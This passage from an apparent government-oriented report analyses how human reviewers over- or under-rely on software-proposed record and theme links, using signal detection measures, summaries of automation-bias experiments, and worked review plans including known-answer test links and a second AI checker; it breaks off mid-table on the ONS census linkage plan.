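Suppose that each link looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer. Wrong links look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. *Sensitivity*, written *d*′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The *criterion*, written *c*, is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer rejects a link, measured from the midpoint between the averages. A higher criterion means that the reviewer is readier to accept. If *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve,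 then

*d*′ = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false rejection rate)

*c* = −½ [*z*(detection rate) + *z*(false rejection rate)].

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, explains that detecting a problem depends on the person's attention, motivation and training, and on whether signs of the problem are visible in time. Skimming lowers sensitivity because the reviewer collects less evidence. Trust, rare errors and the cost of disagreeing mainly raise the criterion, which is how much evidence the reviewer needs before rejecting the system's answer. Anchoring can do both, since a reviewer who starts from that answer may search less and demand more evidence before changing it.

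In the invented example, the review band contains 10,000 links, of which 2,000 are wrong. The software has already accepted another 90,000, including 180 wrong ones. A strict team and a lenient team would produce these results:

| | Strict team | Lenient team |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 70% | 40% |
| False rejection rate | 5% | 2% |
| Wrong links accepted, including the 180 | 780 | 1,380 |
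| Share of accepted links that are wrong | 0.79% | 1.39% |
| Right links lost | 400 | 160 |
| Sensitivity (*d*′) | 2.17 | 1.80 |
| Criterion (*c*) | 0.56 | 1.15 |

The lenient team accepts 600 more wrong links and keeps 240 more correct ones. Its result is better only if losing a correct link does more than 2.5 times as much damage as accepting a wrong one.

The lenient team accepts links more readily than the strict team, and it is also worse at telling right links from wrong ones. If the strict team accepted links more readily, so that it rejected only 2% of right links, it would still catch about 55% of wrong ones. So about half of the 30-point difference in detection comes from the lenient team's readiness to accept links, and the rest comes from its weaker ability to tell right from wrong. Making the lenient team stricter would therefore close only part of the gap. If it rejected 5%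 of right links, it would catch about 56% of wrong ones.

A high criterion can be the right choice. As the *ResQu* paper explains, the best criterion depends on how common errors are and on the costs of each outcome. Suppose reviewers have the strict team's sensitivity and consider accepting a wrong link as bad as rejecting a right one. If 20% of proposals are wrong, they make the fewest mistakes by catching about 67% of the wrong links and rejecting 4% of the right ones. If only 2% are wrong, they make the fewest mistakes by catching 24% of the wrong links and rejecting 0.2% of the right ones.

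Those reviewers would be responding sensibly to the rarity of errors, yet they would let through three-quarters of the wrong links. If accepting a wrong link were ten times as bad as rejecting a correct one, their best detection rate would rise to about 64%. Reviewers therefore need to know how much harm each kind of mistake does.

*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) notes that people who work with a warning system do best if they are more willing to report a problem when the system raises an alert and less willing when it doesn't. By the same logic, a reviewer should need stronger evidence to reject a link that an accurate system supports. Reviewers over-rely on the system when they defer to it more than its accuracy justifies.

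### Why the lenient team looks better

The lenient team's mistakes would be hard to see in ordinary management figures. It approves 90% of the links in the band, compared with 82% for the strict team, so it appears to agree more with the system. If approving a link takes 20 seconds and rejecting one takes 60, it also finishes in 66 hours instead of 76, and skimming would save even more time.

A supervisor who checked only the rejected links would also prefer the lenient team, because 83% of its rejections are correct, compared with 78% for the strict team. Double review would also make the lenient team look better. If reviewers make mistakes independently, two lenient reviewers agree on 87% of links, compared with 84% for two strict ones. None of these figures shows the 1,200 wrong links that the lenient team approved in the band.

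Asking reviewers whether they trust the system wouldn't show whether they rely on it too much. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, distinguishes subjective trust from actual reliance. It adds that few studies have examined the methods for measuring whether reliance is appropriate.

### Checking emissions figures from an AI

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment on a task that resembles link review. They asked 2,784 crowd-workers in the US to mark figures for greenhouse gas emissions as correct or incorrect. Each screen showed a table from a company report and a figure that an AI had supposedly taken from it. The researchers had written the figures themselves and included the kinds of mistakes that language models had made on this task.

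Everyone saw ten tables. The first three figures were all right for some participants and all wrong for the others. Of the remaining seven, four were wrong, and Beck and colleagues scored only these seven. They also varied two other conditions at random:

- Some participants had to enter the right value whenever they marked a figure as incorrect.
- Half could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 in pay, if they finished among the most accurate 10%.

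Participants who had to supply corrections missed more errors than those who did not, but they also rejected fewer right figures. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, though the requirement made no difference to accuracy in regressions that controlled for age, attitudes and other characteristics. These results are more favourable than the abstract, which stresses that the requirement reduced people's engagement and made them more likely to accept wrong figures.

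The extra work therefore seems to have made people more willing to accept figures, but no worse at telling right from wrong. Since wrong figures outnumbered right ones, accuracy could stay level only if the false rejection rate fell by more than the detection rate. Perhaps some participants looked for a better value, failed to find one, and realised that the original was right. The requirement could still do harm in a system where accepting a false link is much worse than losing a correct one.

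Attitudes to AI were the strongest predictor of performance. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had completed a survey of these attitudes. The half with less favourable views caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. The link between scepticism and accuracy may depend on how many proposals are wrong. In this task, rejecting every figure would have scored 57% and accepting every figure 43%. In the invented review band, accepting everything would score 80%, so a sceptical reviewer could easily do worse there than a trusting one.

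Whether the first three figures were wrong or right made no meaningful difference to how people performed later. This is evidence against a strong effect of first impressions, but three correct figures can't reproduce the trust that a reviewer might build over thousands of correct proposals. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied more on a system when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses.

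The bonus made no meaningful difference either. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may already have been doing their best, or that the bonus was too small or seemed out of reach.

The type of error mattered much more. Participants caught 82% of typos, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category of emissions. They caught only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the definitions. A table from BlackBerry had a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with the two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of participants accepted the figure.

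These rates come from very few tables and could change somewhat with different examples. Still, most participants accepted wrong figures on one kind of hard question and rejected a right one on another, which suggests that they lacked the knowledge to judge the figures. The same problem could affect theme links, where an error may be obvious only to someone who knows the theme's definition.

Participants spent an average of 55 seconds on a figure, whether they judged it correctly or not. A normal review time is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer has caught the errors.

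No group worked without suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many errors people missed because they had seen the AI's answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the experiment's result on extra effort as evidence that automation bias persists with new AI tools. The experiment better supports that report's other conclusion, that the size of the bias varies with the task and interface.

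### Experts who receive wrong advice

Professional experience seems to reduce over-reliance but doesn't remove it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms with an AI's suggested rating. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The difference in accuracy within each group reflects both the benefit of correct suggestions and the harm from wrong ones.

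The same paper describes a study by Gaube and colleagues that used advice written by people but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made participants less accurate regardless of how it was labelled. Some apparent automation bias may therefore be a more general tendency to follow advice.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with help from a working AI model. Half of the images had a ten-second time limit. With the AI's help, the mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points on the untimed images and from 15.3 to 12.2 on the timed ones.

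The AI also misled some experts. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for a type of DNA test. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), an expert who had been right without the AI followed its wrong advice across that line. In another 29 assessments, an expert who had been wrong followed its correct advice.

The 7% is hard to interpret. It is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. The rate must have been higher among experts who began with the right answer and then saw wrong advice. But some of them might have crossed the 25% threshold on a second look even without the AI, and no group repeated the task without it, so the size of this effect is unknown.

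Rosbach and colleagues also found what they call moderate anchoring. In their statistical model of the experts' final estimates, the expert's earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. They note that giving independent advice about half the weight is generally rational. The statistical model would probably give the AI's estimate some weight even if the experts had ignored it, because a fresh estimate and an accurate prediction both tend towards the truth.

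When experts had only ten seconds per image, the weight they gave the AI's advice rose from 0.41 to 0.48. They followed wrong advice across the 25% line in 19 of 280 assessments with the time limit and 19 of 280 without it. But when they did so under the limit, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points, compared with 19.4 without it. Experts with more years of experience relied less on the AI.

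### Dutch experiments on public-sector decisions

In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) tested whether people defer more to an algorithm than to human experts. Participants in three Dutch experiments imagined they sat on a school board and had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a written evaluation from a human resources officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting the teacher's performance. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the scores and others that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate.

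The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose which evidence to follow. These are the shares who dismissed the teacher with the lowest score:

| Participants | Score from an algorithm | Score from consultants |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

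Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no evidence of automation bias in any of their three experiments. The small differences among citizens could easily be due to chance, and civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm.

Automation bias here means following an algorithm's advice more than equivalent advice from a person. Every group in the experiments saw a score, so the results can't show how much the score influenced people. Evidence contradicting the score was also right beside it, whereas a reviewer of record links may have to open another screen to find any. Participants who dismissed a score with a stated accuracy of 95% may have relied on it too little.

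Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also looked for *selective adherence*, following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. In the second and third experiments, they gave the lowest-scoring teacher either a typical Dutch or a Moroccan surname, and analysed the answers of participants of Dutch descent. In the second experiment, 12.3% followed the score when the teacher had a Moroccan name, compared with 8.6% when the name was Dutch.

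This evidence is fairly weak. The difference is significant at the usual 5% level in the researchers' planned one-sided test (*p* = 0.042), but not in a two-sided test (*p* = 0.083). Most of the difference came from participants who thought that consultants had produced the score. In that group, 12.9% followed it for the Moroccan name and 6.2% for the Dutch one. Among those who thought an algorithm had produced it, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%. This contrast between the two sources could be due to chance, but the experiment offers little direct evidence of selective adherence to algorithms.

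The pattern reversed among civil servants, 5.0% of whom followed the score when the teacher had a Moroccan name, compared with 8.3% for a Dutch name. The survey took place the month after the Dutch government resigned over a scandal in which the tax authorities had used an algorithm that took account of nationality and had wrongly accused families of benefits fraud. A third of the civil servants mentioned the case when asked for an example of how public bodies use algorithms.

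Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination and more wary of algorithms. They acknowledge that some civil servants may instead have given the answers they thought looked best. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the difference between the algorithm and the consultants was no longer significant, which supports the view that the scandal caused the wariness.

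### When people rely on the system too little

Reviewers can also reject proposals that they should accept. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) combined ten datasets in which 1,229 people made more than 41,000 decisions. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. The AI was right in 77% of cases overall.

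When people disagreed with the AI, they usually kept their own answer. They rejected its advice 80% of the time when it was wrong, but followed it only 34% of the time when it was right. These rates correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of only about 0.4, so people were poor at telling which advice to follow.

People would have been right more often if they had deferred to the AI more. In every 100 cases, the AI disagreed with the person in about 34 and was right in about 21 of those. People reached the right answer in about 17 or 18 of the 34, but would have reached it in about 21 if they had always followed the AI.

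The order of the task may explain some of this stubbornness. In the deepfake and rearrest datasets, people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. They also answered first in the missing-data task by AbdElazim and colleagues, in which few participants switched to the model's suggestion. Reviewers may anchor on whichever answer comes first, whether it is their own or the system's.

### How far the findings apply to trained officials

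Over-reliance seems most likely when reviewers see the proposal before forming their own view and find the proposal hard to verify. It seems less likely when clear evidence against the proposal is on the same screen or when reviewers have recently seen a system fail. Reviewers in the same office could accept wrong links in difficult cases and also reject correct ones that merely look odd.

Training and experience probably help officials, as the results for radiologists and pathologists suggest. However, Berger and colleagues found no systematic difference between high and low performers in how well they judged the AI's advice. The high performers were people who did the task well unaided, and they were not necessarily the most experienced.

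Other features of government work could make over-reliance worse. Errors were common in the laboratory tasks, at four in seven in the scored part of the emissions task and 12 in 40 in the mammogram experiment. The 20% error rate in the invented review band is comparable, but reviewers who check proposals from a very accurate system may see one error in hundreds. They could reasonably become more willing to accept proposals, even if their skill stayed the same. They also work for weeks instead of minutes, so they have more time to grow to trust the system and to get tired.

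Of these studies, only the Dutch experiment tested civil servants, and each made a single decision about invented teachers. Kazim and Tomlinson, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, both warn that automation bias could still develop as officials get used to reliable systems. A department therefore can't infer its own reviewers' detection rate from any of these experiments.

The finding on types of error is the most likely to apply to officials, because it depends on what reviewers know and can see. An experienced reviewer who has no date of birth to compare, or who has never read a theme's definition, is in much the same position as a crowd-worker who doesn't understand the emissions rules.

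## Review procedures that reduce over-reliance

Reviewers sometimes accept wrong links even when the evidence against them is on the screen. A department can reduce these errors by changing the order of the review steps, the effort each answer takes, or the number of reviewers. No procedure can help when the reviewer lacks the evidence needed to judge a link, such as a date of birth to compare. Most experiments on these remedies used students or crowd-workers on tasks other than linking, so they are better evidence of whether a remedy can work than of how much it would help.

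### Judging before seeing the proposal

In a judge-first procedure, the reviewer records an answer, sees the software's proposal, and may then change the answer. This should weaken anchoring, because the reviewer has looked at the evidence before seeing the proposal. The procedure is easy to arrange for theme links, where the reviewer can tick themes on a blank list before the model's ticks appear. It is harder for record links, because showing two records side by side suggests that they match. To reduce this effect, a team can hide the software's score and mix in some pairs that the software rejected.

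Two experiments on having people judge before they see an AI's advice gave opposite results. In one, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 people looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. Some people saw the advice and an explanation at once. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think: they answered first, waited 30 seconds, or had to click to see the advice. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice at once followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for the three designs together, which did not differ significantly from each other. People with no AI did better than either group on the questions the AI got wrong.

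Overall accuracy was almost the same with the designs (57%) as without them (56%), so they must have lowered accuracy by roughly five percentage points on the questions where the AI was right. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also notes that the designs reduced reliance on correct advice.

Spillner and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, asked 298 people to predict whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out, with advice from a simulated AI that was wrong about four of the students. People who made their own prediction before seeing the advice accepted wrong advice significantly more often than people who saw it at once. They also took longer, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.8. One possible reason for the higher acceptance is that some of them had already made the same mistake as the AI, and the matching advice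 then removed any doubt.

Before adopting a rule that reviewers judge each link before seeing the AI's answer, a department should test it on its own links. The reviewers' first answers are useful whatever the test shows, especially if reviewers also rate their confidence. When the 27 participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) disagreed with an AI's answer to a puzzle, they switched to its answer 82% of the time if they had been least confident and 36% of the time if they had been most confident. A supervisor could ask an expert to check the links on which a confident reviewer switched to the AI's answer.

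### Requiring a reason for every decision

On some review forms, reviewers give a reason only when they reject a proposed link. Having them also give a reason when they accept one makes them look for evidence first.

Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, ran an experiment with 129 university students who had each written a short research proposal. A language model gave every student eight suggestions for improving it, four of them deliberately flawed. One flawed suggestion cited a made-up theory with fictitious references. The students accepted or rejected each suggestion, and half also had to write a brief reason each time.

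| | No reason required | Reason required |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |

In link-validation terms, the detection rate rose from 35% to 59%, while the false rejection rate did not increase. Sensitivity (*d*′) rose from about 0.5 to 1.3, so the students became better at telling good suggestions from bad ones. They also became somewhat more willing to reject suggestions.

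Among students who did not accept every suggestion, the median time for all eight decisions was 297 seconds with written reasons and 121 seconds without. Many of the reasons were shallow. Students who accepted flawed suggestions often wrote something like "worth adding", and some who rejected every flawed suggestion gave "Not really necessary" as their reason each time. A completed reason box is therefore poor evidence that someone checked the link. Picking the deciding field or phrase from a menu would be quicker, but Tao and colleagues tested only written reasons.

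Half of the suggestions in this experiment were flawed. If only one proposed link in 50 were wrong, reviewers would write 50 reasons for each wrong link they could catch.

### Making rejection as easy as acceptance

Rejecting a proposed link should take as few clicks as accepting it, and finding the right link should be a separate task, perhaps for someone else. This is meant to remove the extra work that can lead reviewers to accept links they doubt. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, people who did not have to supply corrections caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures.

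Making it as much effort to accept a suggestion as to reject it may not be enough to stop people approving everything. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, a third group could accept all eight suggestions with a single choice, and 32% did. Among students who had to decide on each suggestion separately but gave no reasons, 31% accepted all eight. With about 65 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a difference of 15 percentage points, but it gives no sign of a large effect.

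The European Data Protection Supervisor, in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), points out that people may avoid overriding a system because they fear the consequences if it later turns out to be right. A supervisor who questions reviewers only when they reject a link will add to that fear. Questioning a random selection of acceptances as well would make scrutiny of the two decisions more equal, though it would take some of the supervisor's time.

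### Explanations and evidence

A machine-written explanation can help a reviewer find a mistake or simply make the proposal more persuasive. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which people believed plausible explanations without examining their accuracy or logic. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. An explanation that directs the reviewer to the evidence is therefore more promising than one that only gives reasons to accept the answer.

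*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) tested explanations of this kind on Los Angeles court cases brought by companies that buy unpaid debts and sue to collect them. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant does not respond. Reviewers must check each file, which averages about 55 pages, against a list of legal requirements.

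For each requirement, the researchers' AI assistant finds the relevant pages, extracts quotes and tables, and confirms that they appear in the file. It then recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and writes an explanation that cites the quotes and tables. The reviewer can click a citation to see the original page.

The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student had up to ten minutes for each of 12 cases. The published comparison uses 204 case reviews from each group. The total of 408 is about half the 792 reviews that 66 students would produce by reading 12 cases each, and the paper does not explain the difference.

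With the assistant, average accuracy on a requirement rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94%, and the time per requirement fell by 26%. These were the results for the five requirements that some cases failed:

| Requirement | Failures | Failures caught, without and with AI | Rejections that were right, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit for suing | 32 | 91%, 97% | 41%, 57% |
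| Debtor's address | 19 | 68%, 63% | 34%, 57% |
| Request consistent with the complaint | 18 | 61%, 94% | 46%, 49% |
| Balance owed | 14 | 79%, 86% | 30%, 57% |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 6 | 50%, 50% | 12%, 21% |

Together, the published figures imply that the detection rate rose from about 75% to 84%, while the false rejection rate fell from about 11% to 6%. Roughly nine in ten of the mistakes that the assistant prevented were false rejections. Students working alone had often missed a fact that was in the file, and the citations showed them where it was. Accuracy improved most for requirements that involved searching many pages.

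Some over-reliance remained. Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but students without it tended to do slightly better on the same cases. The assistant alone was right about 93% of the time, and adding a student improved accuracy by only about one percentage point, which was not statistically significant. No group saw recommendations without citations, so the experiment can't show how much the citations helped. The results also come from a single session. Worledge and colleagues warn that over-reliance may develop over months of use, and they plan a year-long study at the court.

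The same approach could highlight the evidence against a link. For record links, the software can put the fields that lowered the match score at the top of the screen. For theme links, the model can quote the words it relied on, along with any part of the theme's definition that those words do not meet. Reviewers would probably also reject more correct links, because a house move or a nickname can look like evidence against a match. None of these experiments tested such a display on its own.

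### Limiting quotas

A quota encourages reviewers to accept whatever they can't settle quickly. Research attorneys at the Los Angeles court, who have a heavy caseload, spend an average of about four minutes on a case, checking more than a dozen requirements. Worledge and colleagues sampled 92 requests for default judgment and found that the court had rejected none, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment.

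Law students without the AI, who had up to ten minutes and an explicit checklist, rejected eight of the 11 cases with defects this serious. The extra time may not be the main reason, since the checklist could have helped and people in a study may be more willing to reject cases. Still, the comparison fits Rosbach and colleagues' finding that pathologists gave an AI's advice more weight when they had only ten seconds.

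A team that doesn't have enough time for every link can review fewer links instead of spending less time on each. In 250 hours, it can review 10,000 links at 90 seconds each. At two minutes each, it can review 7,500 and must decide what to do with the other 2,500.

### Choosing and training reviewers

Experience protects reviewers from over-reliance less than people often assume. In the mammogram experiment described earlier, even very experienced radiologists did much worse when the AI's suggestion was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that moderately experienced radiologists gave the right rating only 24.8% of the time in those cases, little better than inexperienced ones. A department may therefore gain little by hiring reviewers with a few years' experience. Testing candidates on links whose answers are already known would be a more direct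 way to select them.

General training about AI does not eliminate over-reliance. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. The group given recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 14 percentage points lower, after statistical adjustment, than the group given recommendations without errors.

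All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped, but it does show that trained people remain vulnerable to over-reliance. For link review, training in the task itself is probably more useful than such a course, since spotting many of the errors that people missed in the emissions experiment required knowledge of the definitions. Reviewers could practise on pairs of twins, swapped names and easily confused themes, and see the right answer after each one.

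### Two independent reviewers

Double review helps only when the second reviewer catches wrong links that the first one missed. Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of wrong links. If their misses are unrelated, the second reviewer misses 30% of the wrong links the first one missed, so both miss 9% of all wrong links. If they miss exactly the same links, both miss 30% and the second review catches nothing new. Halfway between these cases, both miss 19.5%.

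If two reviewers each miss 30% of wrong links, and their misses are independent, both will miss 9%. Reviewers who see the same proposal may accept it for the same reason, which moves the joint rate towards 30%. Even if neither sees the system's answer, their misses will overlap more than independence implies when some wrong links are harder to catch than others. Suppose each reviewer misses 5% of the easier half and 55% of the harder half. Each still misses 30% overall, but both miss about 0.25% of the easy links and 30% of the hard ones, or 15% of the total. The 9% figure is therefore a best case, which assumes that all wrong links are equally hard to catch.

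The result also depends on how the team handles disagreements between reviewers. If a single rejection removes a link, and each of two reviewers wrongly rejects 5% of correct links, the team could lose nearly 10% of the correct links. Sending disagreements to an expert prevents most of this loss.

Worledge and colleagues used independent readings to set the correct answers for their study. On the five requirements that some cases failed, readers agreed 88% to 97% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.50 to 0.77. They therefore had three people label every case and took the majority answer. Each reading took an average of 14 minutes, so each case took about 42 minutes, ten times as long as the court has available. The researchers did not measure how much the extra readings improved accuracy.

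To make two reviewers less likely to miss the same things, a team should hide each reviewer's answer from the other and hide the system's proposal from at least one of them. For theme links, one reviewer could start from a blank list while the other corrects the model's ticks.

### A second AI model as checker

A second model can check every proposed link at little cost and flag possible errors. It isn't affected by fatigue, and it can catch slips such as a swapped digit or a theme that doesn't fit the text.

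*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of model-based warnings with 72 doctors who had AI training. They assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, three of which contained serious errors that the researchers had planted. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case. The light's colour reflected the average accuracy rating that three language models from different families gave the recommendation. Doctors who received this help scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. The trial tested the two kinds of information together, so the traffic light may account for only part of the gain. Planted errors may also be easier for other models to detect than mistakes a model makes on its own.

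The main weakness of a second model is that it may share the first one's mistakes. A checker that rejects 70% of wrong links in a general test could reject far fewer of the wrong links that the first model proposes. The overlap is likely to be large in three situations:

- Both models rely on the same misleading or incomplete data, as with twins whose first names are missing.
- Both come from the same family or learned from similar examples.
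- The checker reads the first model's explanation before it answers.

Only new evidence can help with the first of these. A team can reduce the second by using a different kind of model as the checker, such as a language model to check links from Fellegi and Sunter's method. It can avoid the last by giving the checker only the records or the text.

When two models agree on a link, reviewers may be less willing to object to it, a problem that *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) studies as conformity pressure. Reviewers should therefore judge each link before they see the checking model's result. They still need to decide the links flagged for disagreement and read some of the others, because a mistake that both models make will not be flagged. They also need to obtain missing evidence, for example by contacting a records office.

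### Spending 250 hours on the review band

Suppose a team has 250 hours to review the hypothetical review band of 10,000 links, 2,000 of which are wrong. The assumptions are the same as in the earlier comparison of single and double review, including that reviewers check 40 links an hour, catch 60% of the wrong links and reject 5% of the correct ones. The team accepts any link that nobody has time to read.

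Two plans need further assumptions. In the first, written reasons raise the detection rate to 80% but slow review to 16 links an hour, in line with the extra time in the experiment by Tao and colleagues. In the second, the AI checker flags 70% of the wrong links and 10% of the right ones, or 2,200 links in all.

| Plan | Wrong links accepted | Right links lost |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer reads all 10,000 | 800 | 400 |
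| One reviewer reads 8,620, and an expert checks every rejection | 970 | 0 |
| One reviewer reads 4,000 and writes a reason each time | 1,360 | 160 |
| Two reviewers read 4,600, and an expert settles disagreements | 1,230 | 9 |
| Two reviewers read the 2,200 flagged links, one reads 4,440 of the rest, and an expert settles disagreements and checks the single reviewer's rejections | 620 | 2 |

Written reasons and double review work poorly when the team applies them to a random part of the band, because more than half of the links go unread. They become worthwhile when the team applies them to the links the checker has picked out as most likely to be wrong. The team then accepts fewer wrong links than it would by reading the whole band once, and loses almost no right ones. The team should mix flagged and unflagged links in one queue so reviewers can't tell which is which.

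The plan's advantage depends on how often both reviewers miss the same wrong links. If their misses fall halfway between independent and identical, the number of wrong links accepted rises from 620 to about 770. In that case, written reasons may be a better use of time on the flagged links. They would take 138 hours and let through 280 of the 1,400 wrong links in that group, while double review would take 119 hours and let through 392.

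A checker that shares the first model's weaknesses does more damage. If it flags only 30% of the wrong links, the same plan accepts about 910 of them and still loses only two right ones. Reading the whole band once would then be better if accepting a wrong link does more than about 3.6 times the harm of losing a right one. Before choosing, the team should test the checker on a sample of the first model's proposals that are already known to be right or wrong.

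## Measuring whether the review catches errors

After choosing a review procedure, a department still needs to know how many wrong links its reviewers approve. It can't work this out from the approval rate, which may be high because the software is accurate or because the reviewers are inattentive.

### Why agreement says little

A team can also have two people review the same links and report how often they agree, but much of that agreement may be chance. Suppose two reviewers each accept 90% of links and give the same answer on 86%. If they had answered at random at those rates, they would both have accepted 81% of the links and both rejected 1%, so they would have agreed on 82%. *Cohen's kappa* measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

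kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.22.

Each reviewer rejected only 3% of the links. When one rejected a link, the other also rejected it only 30% of the time.

Kappa also depends on how common wrong links are. If two reviewers each catch 80% of wrong links, reject 2% of right ones and make their mistakes independently, their kappa is 0.67 when 20% of the links are wrong, but 0.35 when only 2% are. A department therefore can't compare reviewers by kappa unless they worked on similar links.

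Agreement is even less informative when both reviewers have seen the same proposal. If both leave a wrong theme ticked, their shared mistake counts as agreement. Beck and colleagues warn that studies of AI-assisted labelling may overestimate quality for this reason. They cite earlier work in which people who corrected automatic labels made more systematic errors, while people who worked unaided made more random ones.

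Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this by having 410 crowd-workers link themes to quotes from community conversations in New York and Boston. Some worked unaided, and others saw themes suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1. Five people labelled each quote in each condition, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Among people who saw suggestions, choices shifted strongly towards the suggested themes. The models appeared significantly better when scored against the assisted labels than against the unaided ones.

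Because the quotes and themes were the same in both conditions, this is close to the comparison that the Department for Transport's blind and open tests could not provide. It shows that seeing a proposal can raise a model's score, but not how many of the changed labels were mistakes, because the themes were open to interpretation.

### Testing reviewers with known-answer links

A *known-answer link* is a link whose true status the team already knows. The team places it in the ordinary queue to see whether the reviewer judges it correctly. The detection rate is the share of wrong known-answer links that the reviewer rejects, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct ones that the reviewer rejects.

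For record links, the team can get the correct answer from an identifier that the reviewer doesn't see, such as an NHS number. To build a wrong link, the team can pair a record with its closest wrong candidate, such as the record of a twin or someone with the same name. It can also reuse false links that the software has proposed, which are more realistic but include only errors that somebody has already noticed. For theme links, several experts who haven't seen the model's answer can agree on the themes, and the team can then add a plausible wrong one.

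The known-answer test links should resemble the software's real proposals in difficulty, type of error and share of errors. If half of the test links are wrong in a queue where errors are normally rare, reviewers may notice more errors than usual and become more suspicious. The team must remove the test links before it uses the data.

The number of known-answer links needed depends on how precise the estimate must be. If reviewers catch about 60% of wrong links, a test with 100 wrong links gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 370 wrong links. If 20% of the known-answer links are wrong, as in the invented review band, the team needs 1,850 known-answer links in total, which take about 46 hours to review at 40 links an hour.

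Scores for individual reviewers are much less certain. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 wrong links, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Supervisors should collect results over several weeks before they rank reviewers.

Test links that reviewers can recognise make the review look better than it is. Suppose reviewers recognise half of the wrong test links as tests, perhaps because the names look made up, and reject all of those. If they catch 60% of the rest, their measured detection rate is 80%. In the hypothetical band with 2,000 wrong links, the team would expect 400 to get through, but at the true detection rate of 60%, 800 would.

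Easy test links cause a similar problem. Schroeder and colleagues gave each crowd-worker two check questions, chosen because nearly everyone in an earlier group agreed on the answer. Workers failed 11.6% of these checks, with no significant difference between those who saw suggestions and those who didn't, even though the suggestions strongly changed answers to the other questions. Checks like these can identify people who don't understand the task, but they can't show whether someone will reject a plausible wrong proposal.

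### How the ONS planned to find false links

Known-answer links test the reviewers, but the people who use the data also need to know how many errors remain in the final links. For the 2021 Census, the ONS aimed for under 0.1% false links and under 0.25% missed links. With as many links as in 2011, these targets would allow fewer than 650 false links and fewer than 1,629 missed ones.

False links were so rare that a simple random sample would have found hardly any. Shipsey and Edwards therefore proposed to concentrate on links where the exact rules and the match score gave different signals. They worked out the plan on data from 2011:

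| Exact rule links the pair? | Match score | Links | Number to check |
|---|---|---|---|
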